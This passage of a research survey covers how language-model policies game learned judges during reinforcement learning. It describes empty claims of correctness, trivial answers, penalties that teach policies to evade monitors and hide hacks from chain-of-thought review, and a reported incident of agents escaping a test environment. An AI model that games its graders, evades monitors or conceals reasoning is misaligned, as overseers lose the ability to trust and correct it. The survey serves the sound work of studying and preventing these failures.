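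The medical gains are also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. When they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, the late gold score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training on the full rubric. The largest science gains are bigger than this difference between runs. In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

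Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on how consistently an exploit earns reward. If each criterion survives with probability $1-f$, an answer's average lead over the rest of its group shrinks by the same factor wherever the lead comes from. But the variance of that lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's mark on it exceeds the group's average. Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth a point each. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 5, but the first has a standard deviation of 5 and the second only 1.6. The reward for broad improvement is therefore steadier than the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion. The trick still earns reward on average, though, so dropout discourages it without ruling it out. Yang and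 colleagues present this as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where dropping criteria separately had done better in an earlier pair of runs.

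### Unearned claims of correctness

An answer can claim to meet a criterion without meeting it. If a criterion requires a full derivation, for example, the answer might state that "a full derivation is provided" but include no mathematics. The judge should check this claim, but it may instead accept it as evidence that the criterion is met.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a severe case while training small Qwen2.5 models on scientific questions with rubrics. A larger model that could see each rubric first wrote answers designed to score as highly as possible, and the policy learned to imitate them. The researchers then trained the policy with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, the judge gave full marks to one policy that answered a request for a derivation in statistical physics by stating that the derivation was present, that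 the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric.

To measure how much of the policy's score came from such claims, the researchers searched 4,096 of its answers for phrases about correctness or the rubric and flagged 3,082 of them (75%). The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. The remaining answers kept their original scores.

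| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After removing credit based on missing or empty quotations | 0.404 |

The flagged answers lost an average of 0.54 points each in the regrading. The judge was the same model both times and could reject many of the claims when instructed to look for them, so its original mistakes were not simply due to a lack of capability. This makes the remedy easy to apply, but the lower scores are still one language model's judgments, and a stricter prompt may also make the judge reject some real content.

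The original scores had also stopped giving the policy useful feedback in 41% of the groups. The rubric gave all eight answers in those groups full marks, so GRPO could not reinforce one over another, and an honest derivation could not have earned more than the empty claims.

Another policy, trained with the same judge and rubrics, rarely made these claims. Before reinforcement learning, it had written its own answers and learned, word by word, which continuations the larger model gave high probability. The phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading those lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that imitating complete answers taught the first policy to make the claims, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. The judge regraded too few of the second policy's answers for the small drop to be evidence that the stricter prompt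 treats honest answers fairly.

The problem persisted without the instruction to maximise the score. In a separate run, the larger model was told only to give a complete answer based on the rubric, and it learned to write outlines instead of claims. Asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, it listed the points an answer should discuss without discussing them, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" flagged 43% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

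### Meaningless answers

A judge is trained mainly on genuine attempts at a question, so it gets little training in rejecting answers that aren't attempts at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and the judge was marking them correct.

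This judge had a reference answer to compare with each response, which should have made judging easy. Zhao and colleagues tested ten trivial responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
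| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the defence Zhao and colleagues propose. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. These sentences usually state a plan and contain no part of the answer. None of them matched the ten test responses, so the judge had generalised from one kind of empty answer to others, including punctuation alone. Its accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed.

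However, most of the improvement came from training on 160,000 ordinary verdicts, which had already reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The empty openings mainly removed the remaining weak spots, which could still have mattered because a policy needs only one to game the judge.

Two common ways of improving a judge, taking a majority vote over reasoned verdicts and using a larger model, were unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason in writing and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7B and 14B judges had low false-positive rates and good accuracy, while the 32B and 72B judges accepted more of the trivial responses.

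Hiding the question from the judge helped much more. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference answer, its average false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. One possible explanation is that a capable judge that sees the question solves it, then accepts the response because its own solution matches the reference answer, regardless of what the policy wrote. The rate fell from 51% to 5% on one set of general reasoning questions, but only from 62% to 50% on another. Judges also often need to see general reasoning questions to grade the answers at all.

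### Why a list of a judge's weaknesses is not enough

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to use a learned judge for mathematics. Fixed rules for comparing a policy's final answer with the correct one almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unusual format. The problem was worse with stronger policies, which solved harder problems whose answers were more complicated.

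In one experiment, a small language model rechecked the answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. This raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Training the small model to be a better judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but policies learned to hack the trained judge, and the best score with it was only 55.6.

Huang and colleagues then tested judges with meaningless text and unearned claims. Judges that write out their reasoning were easy to fool, whether or not they had special training. Judges that output only a verdict were much more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed no sign of hacking.

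The small model had failed many of these tests before its extra training, yet the policy trained with it had not exploited it. A list of what a judge wrongly accepts includes weaknesses that a policy may never find.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain the difference with a simple argument. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded examples per training step the exploit's exposure:

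$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that exploit. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, even if the judge accepted another pattern more often.

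One of their runs shows how the more acceptable of two competing patterns can lose. The policy, which wrote 256 responses per step, made two kinds of unearned claim, one asserting expertise and the other asserting that a proof existed.

| | Claim of expertise | Claim that a proof exists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected responses per step | 5.5 | 1.5 |
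| False-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The judge was much more likely to accept the policy's claim that a proof existed than its claim of expertise. But the policy claimed expertise so much more often that it earned more than twice as many rewards per step that way. It was exploiting the expertise claim by step 60, and it stopped claiming that a proof existed.

To test the prediction more widely, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 known patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish, empty openings and several kinds of unearned claim. The policy almost never produced these by itself, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for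 one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. Varying the shares let them separate how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

They then measured each pattern's false-positive rate and its share of the policy's responses, recorded their predictions, and ran 36 training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong responses that contained it and were accepted had risen by at least five percentage points, as a share of all test responses, at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest share of the policy's responses in 2. In 5 of the 12, it ranked first on neither false-positive rate nor share of responses.

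Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. By the time it began, the first exploited pattern in each run had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. If a pattern needs about that many rewards to take hold, doubling its exposure should halve the time it takes. The runs came close to this, with the starting step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure.

Across the 24 runs in the main part of the experiment, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate alone is therefore already a good guide to which patterns a policy will exploit. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of them it will exploit first.

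### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues paired 12 runs on hard problems with 12 on easy ones. The starting policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The judges accepted the exploit patterns equally often on both kinds of problem, so their acceptance rates can't explain the difference.

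In GRPO, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only response the judge accepts, and its advantage is then about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, the exploit's advantage is only 0.54. In the experiment, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

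Whether training makes a pattern more common also depends on the judge's average acceptance rate. Suppose the judge accepts a claim 61% of the time. On hard problems, where it accepts 21% of all responses, the claim does much better than an ordinary attempt. On easy problems, where it accepts 65%, the claim does slightly worse, so training makes it rarer. Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this effect, which raised its ability to separate exploited from unexploited patterns from 97% to 99%.

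The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But the result supports the earlier argument that a learned judge is least safe on tasks far beyond the policy's current ability.

### Why policies exploited the more accurate judge

In the same experiment, the judge that Huang and colleagues had trained was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers than the model it came from (0.979 versus 0.933). Yet policies exploited the trained judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one.

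The accuracy test could not have predicted this, because it consisted of ordinary answers. Before Lyu and colleagues taught it the patterns, the policy had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The trained judge accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and "Thought process:" to 61%, compared with 37%. With the same starting policy, the trained judge's higher false-positive rates gave the patterns more exposure. Only one run with the original judge reached the level of exposure at which exploitation occurred, and the policy did exploit the judge in that run.

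Training may not be the only reason for the difference. The trained judge's prompt included the question, while the original judge's did not. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can greatly increase false positives.

Greater accuracy did not itself make a judge easier to exploit. The most robust of the four main judges had an accuracy of 0.985. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. In Scale AI's rubric experiments, the more accurate judge was also safer.

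### Blocking one exploit

Engineers who discover an exploit can add a rule that rejects it. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked this way, the policy still found an exploit in all four.

In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This didn't change which exploit came first, because the policy was already moving towards a different one. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

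Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for an average response, so producing it gave the policy almost no advantage. The policy exploited the third-ranked pattern instead.

One exploit can also replace another without any intervention. In one run, a policy first learned to answer with an opening brace, which the judge accepted 69% of the time. "Thought process:" was much rarer at first, but the judge accepted it 86% of the time. Once most responses in a group were braces, the group's average acceptance rate was close to 69%, so the rarer answer did better than average, and it had taken over by the end of the run. Blocking only the brace would therefore have left in place an exploit that the judge accepted more often.

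### Auditing before training

Estimating exposure takes little enough compute that engineers can do it before training begins. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often a policy produced each pattern from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs, and tested each judge on 471 problems per pattern. Engineers can use the results to choose a judge or to decide which exploits to include in its training data.

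Such tests are still necessary for newer models. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted an opening brace on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy with deliberately planted patterns. In most runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues also planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six of those runs, including the one in which claims of expertise and proof competed. Without planting, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Other policies have found similar exploits without planting, as in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues,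 but nobody has yet tested whether exposure would have predicted them.

An audit can also miss rare patterns that matter in a longer run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its exposure could still be as high as 0.19. At that exposure, the policy would begin to exploit it after about 1,500 steps, if the relationship between exposure and time held that far. These experiments ran for only 300 steps, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. And an audit of known patterns can't detect exploits that nobody has thought to test for, which are the kind that attacker models are meant to find.

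## Does penalising exploitation remove it or hide it?

Once engineers know what an exploit looks like, they can build a detector for it and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector fires. The policy can then reduce the penalty by exploiting less, or by exploiting as much as before in ways that trigger the detector less often, and training reinforces either change if it raises the reward.

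Researchers call such a detector a monitor. It can be a language model that reads the policy's output, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. A monitor whose verdicts affect the reward is part of the judge, so the policy can exploit its mistakes too. The auditor in Beigi and colleagues' gated reward is one such monitor.

### The expected payoff of an exploit

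Suppose an exploit gains $g$, the monitor catches it with probability $p$, and the policy loses $c$ each time. The expected payoff of the exploit is

$$g - p\,c.$$

If honest work earns $h$ on average, it pays better than the exploit when $p\,c$ is greater than $g - h$.

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 1 if the monitor catches it, while honest work earns 0.4 on average because many attempts fail. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, each earns 0.1 on average and honest work earns more reward, but if it catches only 50%, each earns 0.5 and exploiting earns more. The two earn the same when the monitor catches 60%.

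A policy whose exploits trigger the monitor 90% of the time can gain 0.3 in reward by switching to honest work, or 0.7 by switching to a version of the exploit that the monitor catches only 20% of the time. But it will learn to evade the monitor only if it sometimes produces such versions.

The average reward over all answers shows when the incentive to evade is strong. If a share $x$ of the answers are exploits, and the monitor raises a false alarm on honest work with probability $f$, the average is

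$$x\,(g - p\,c) + (1 - x)(h - f\,c).$$

Lowering $p$ by 10 percentage points adds $0.1\,x\,c$ to this average. With a penalty of 1, that is 0.05 if half the answers are exploits, but only 0.001 if 1% are. If a monitor stops an exploit while it is still rare, the policy therefore gains little from evading the monitor. A larger penalty increases the advantage of honest work over exploits, but it also increases the reward difference between undetected and detected exploits.

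### Monitors that read the policy's reasoning

Many language models reason in a written chain of thought before they answer. This text can reveal a hack that is hard to see in the answer. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a language model monitoring a policy's chain of thought detected hacking well. But when they rewarded the policy for passing the monitor, the policy could keep hacking without revealing it in its chain of thought.

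In the formula, $p$ fell and $x$ did not. Engineers would have been better off without the penalty, because their monitor could still have detected the hacking.

Baker and colleagues showed that this can happen. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, investigated when it does. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it learned to hack without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

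| Environment | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Short biographies | The number of facts, the share that are true, and overall quality | Inventing facts |

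The policy answered without a chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers or its activations. The experiments therefore test penalties in general and do not repeat the case that Baker and colleagues studied. Wong and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, with the training data in a different order each time, which makes their comparisons more reliable than the many results on learned judges that come from single runs.

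### Why accurate monitors failed

For the programming problems, Wong and colleagues first tried two simple monitors, Qwen3 235B, which is a language model far larger than the policy, and a probe trained on examples of hacking from other datasets. They set each monitor to wrongly flag about 5% of honest answers and subtracted a penalty whenever it flagged an answer. In most runs, the policy still learned to hack. Policies trained with the language model as monitor were only slightly better at solving problems than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

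To find out why, the researchers built artificial monitors by flipping a random share of the correct labels, which gave monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. A policy cannot learn to exploit random errors, so these monitors' detection rates stay the same however long training lasts. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The real monitors were therefore weak mainly because their errors followed a pattern, and less because of how many errors they made.

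Wong and colleagues also worked out what each choice was worth to the policy under the 90% monitor, and a penalty of 3 points reproduces their figures. A successful hack earned 3.5 points before the penalty, which left

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

The policy could solve about 35% of the problems when hacking usually broke out. Counting false alarms, an honest attempt was worth

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

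Honest work earned more reward than hacking because of the artificial monitor. At the same false-alarm rate, hacking would earn more if the detection rate fell below 75%.

Real monitors lost far more than that. In three training runs against Qwen3 235B, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Three other language models that played no part in training lost between 30 and 34 points on the same runs. A second, similar monitor may therefore be a poor check on whether a policy has learned to evade the first. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs, and stronger models or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

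The four language models scored about equally well on a fixed test before training. When they were used as monitors during training, the more capable models lost less accuracy, and the policies trained with them learned more. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the monitor reason before its verdict improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's. As with the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a monitor's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its accuracy when a policy was trained against it.

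### How heavy the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues set the penalty at half, one or two times the 3-point reward for a correct solution. The table shows the payoff calculation for each penalty, still assuming a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and flags 10% of honest attempts.

| Penalty | Value of a hack | Value of an honest attempt | Detection rate at which they are equal | Gain per hack if detection falls 10 points |
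|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.40 | None | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 75% | 0.30 |
| 6 | −1.90 | 0.95 | 42.5% | 0.60 |

At the lightest penalty, hacking would earn more reward than honest work even if the monitor caught every case, so the policy doesn't need to evade it. At the heaviest, honest work earns more even if the monitor misses more than half of the hacks, but evading the monitor increases the reward for a hack by four times as much as it does at the lightest penalty.

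The experiments supported this on both counts. Light penalties and monitors that rarely fired did not stop the policy from hacking, and fewer runs ended in hacking when penalties were larger relative to the rest of the reward (correlation −0.65). But with probes, larger penalties also went with more drift, though this relation was much weaker (correlation of magnitude 0.24). Drift is how much lower the probe scored the trained model than the starting model on the same text. In the most extreme setting, which combined the heaviest weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

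Under ordinary probe penalties, drift appeared only after hacking had become common. The payoff formula predicts this, since evasion is worth little while exploits are rare. Another experiment fits the formula less well. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs of the same programming environment, then used it as a monitor. When they repeated those three runs, the policy neither hacked nor drifted. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the 0.24 for the original probe. The policy was becoming harder for the probe to read even though hacking had not become common.

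False alarms may be part of the reason. The policy also gains by lowering $f$, the chance that honest work triggers the penalty. Changes that make honest answers look safer to a probe could make hacks look safer too. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a low rate of hacking during training does not prove that the monitor still works.

Instead of penalising flagged answers, engineers can drop them from the training data, which is called screening. The policy then gets neither a reward nor a penalty for a hack that the monitor catches. With probes, screening prevented drift completely, although the policy could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no improvement when the monitors were language models.

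### Why easier problems helped

A penalty works by making an honest attempt the better choice, and an honest attempt is worth more when the policy can do the task. Wong and colleagues compared three equally sized sets of programming problems. For each set, the table shows the share of problems the policy could solve before training and what an honest attempt would be worth, calculated as above with a penalty of 3.

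| Problems | Solved before training | Value of an honest attempt | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Medium | 38% | 1.34 | 72% |
| Easy | 49% | 1.67 | 61% |

A monitor that catches 90% of hacks only just makes honesty as valuable as hacking on the hard set, but it has a large margin for error on the easy set.

Policies trained on easier problems hacked less often, with or without a monitor. Without one, every run on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. A penalty can't explain this difference, since these runs had no monitor, but GRPO may. Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggested that GRPO reinforces a hack less strongly when many honest attempts also earn full marks.

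Training on easier problems might only have delayed the hacking, so the researchers extended the runs on the easy set from 400 steps to 800. Neither hacking nor performance on the test problems changed much. Using easier problems is a limited remedy, though, because engineers often want reinforcement learning to teach a policy what it cannot yet do.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical questions and the biographies. They made the monitors flag responses more readily, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and used either a more capable language model or a probe with screening. In the medical environment, the original probe had not reduced sycophancy, but the improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved language-model monitor reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both reduced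 sycophancy to the level of a policy trained without the loophole.

Results on the biographies were more divided. The improved language-model monitor reduced hacking by 86.2 points, eliminating nearly all that training had added, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Screening and easier prompts made the probe slightly less effective on this task.

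These experiments show that a penalty can remove a hack, at least from a small model. But the researchers knew which hack to expect in each environment and could label it automatically, which also let them see when a monitor had failed. Engineers training a larger model on varied tasks would have neither advantage. Wong and colleagues recommend using monitoring alongside careful environment design, not in place of it.

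### The cost of leaving a hack in place

A policy that learns a harmless-looking hack may also learn broader misbehaviour, so leaving the hack unpenalised to keep the monitor reliable carries a risk. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to hack coding environments used in production went on to misbehave in other ways. The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests this happens because the policy learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It adds that the resulting behaviour can include concealing intentions and can survive later safety training.

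Wong and colleagues point out that the researchers primed the models in that experiment to hack, so the models did not find the hacks entirely on their own. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens once a model has learned to hack than of how often ordinary training teaches it to. Even so, the result makes tolerating a known hack a poor option. A penalty that hides the hack may be no better, because the policy would still earn reward for hacking and could generalise from it in the same way, while engineers would have less evidence of the problem.

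### Should a monitor be part of the reward?

The case for including a monitor is that training otherwise rewards the policy for behaviour that engineers already know is wrong. Repairing the environment would be better, but engineers can't always find the flaw or rewrite thousands of tasks. The results on medical questions and biographies show that a well-chosen monitor can suppress hacking with little downside. Nanda, one of the researchers behind those results, has argued that training against probes and similar tools deserves study in its own right.

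Some people want to keep monitors out of the reward so that the policy doesn't learn to evade them. Engineers can then still use the monitors to decide when to stop a run or which environment to repair. These decisions also put some pressure on the policy to evade the monitors, since engineers tend to keep the runs that look clean, but much less than training against the monitors would. One programming run in Wong and colleagues' study scored 102,400 answers, whereas an engineer who uses a monitor to pick the best of ten finished runs makes a single choice.

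OpenAI's stated practice falls between these positions. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the structured safety documentation it thinks developers should complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, but also recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. The reward can then depend on what the policy does, while monitors that don't affect the reward can still read the policy's reasoning.

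Hiding a model's reasoning from the judge may not fully protect it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that training on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought. For instance, if a judge penalises answers that admit to a shortcut, the model could also stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Redwood Research also notes that new models often train on the outputs of older ones and may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. It warns against focusing only on the graders, since these other influences could matter more than a small amount of direct grading of the reasoning.

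### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

The rule is also hard to follow in practice. Redwood Research wrote its review after OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, smaller error that also affected Opus 4.6.

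OpenAI concluded that its own mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the models' reasoning had not changed the graders' scores in any easily measured way, and the models' monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from their reasoning) had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability.

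Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. It explained the remaining concern with a hypothetical case. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and the grader marked it down each time, the penalty would affect only 1.5 episodes in every 100,000. That is too few to change the model's general monitorability score, but frontier training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed signs of this kind at around 3%.

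Most of OpenAI's other experiments applied more pressure to the reasoning than the accident had and found no substantial change. However, they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Rare admissions could disappear sooner than a confident tone changes, and nobody has published a test of whether they do.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 there was good reason to think models could not easily disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models how to write their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in it. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced models' ability to follow such instructions by more than a factor of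 ten.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. At the same length, GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed only 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The March figure isn't directly comparable because it is for longer reasoning, which is harder to control, but the rise across the three newer models is large.

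OpenAI's standard evaluations also found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour, even when researchers did nothing to encourage evasion. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding rests largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

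A model may be able to hide something without having learned to do so from a penalty, and penalties may not have caused the decline. A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning appears in text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

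Astra's control over its reasoning still matters for penalties, because a policy that can change its reasoning at will is more likely to produce evasive reasoning, which training can then reinforce. GPT-5.4 Thinking had little of this control, so past accidents with models like it may be a poor guide to how the same mistake would affect a more capable model.

OpenAI has since put more effort into monitoring that alerts people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that, by October 2026, covered all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)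 adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

The company tested the new system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but those agents had never trained against the new monitors, so the test cannot show how well the monitors would detect a policy that had learned to evade them.

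## Can a policy corrupt the judge instead of fooling it?

The exploits described so far depend on the judge making a mistake about its input. A policy that can run programs and edit files may instead be able to tamper with the judge, its inputs or its training data. This can work even against a judge that would grade every accurate record correctly.

### Rocks, diamonds and three kinds of tampering

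*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates tampering using the example of a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the true reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The reward program stores a value of +1 or −1 for each kind of object, and the robot can flip a value by stepping on a particular square. A user stands on another square and restores the correct values whenever the robot passes.

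Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks. The table compares the reward the robot receives with the true reward.

| What the robot does | Reward received | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flips the value of rocks to +1 and pushes everything in | 4 | −2 |
| Starts with both values wrong, avoids the user and pushes in the rocks | 3 | −3 |
| Tapes four pictures of diamonds to its camera and looks at the goal area | 4 | 0 |

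Flipping the value is tampering with the reward function, which some researchers call wireheading. A language model could do the same by editing the program that grades it. Avoiding the user is feedback tampering because it prevents a correction that the reward function was meant to learn from. Taping pictures to the camera is input tampering, and a language model could do something similar by falsifying the log of its commands. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, while the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists it separately. The separate category is useful here because feedback tampering can only affect a judge that keeps learning.

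The rule of diamonds minus rocks is correct, and the program counts correctly, so a more accurate judge would not help. A judge could withhold reward when the robot tapes pictures to its camera, but only if the judge had a genuine record of everything the robot had done. Even then, it couldn't penalize the robot for replacing the reward function, because the original function would no longer decide the reward.

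Input tampering, which overlaps with reward gaming, changes the link between what happened and what the judge receives in a way the designers didn't intend. An answer that falsely claims to contain a derivation fools the judge without tampering, because the judge still receives the answer as the policy wrote it. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering either, because the designers expected it.

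### How a policy shapes a judge that learns

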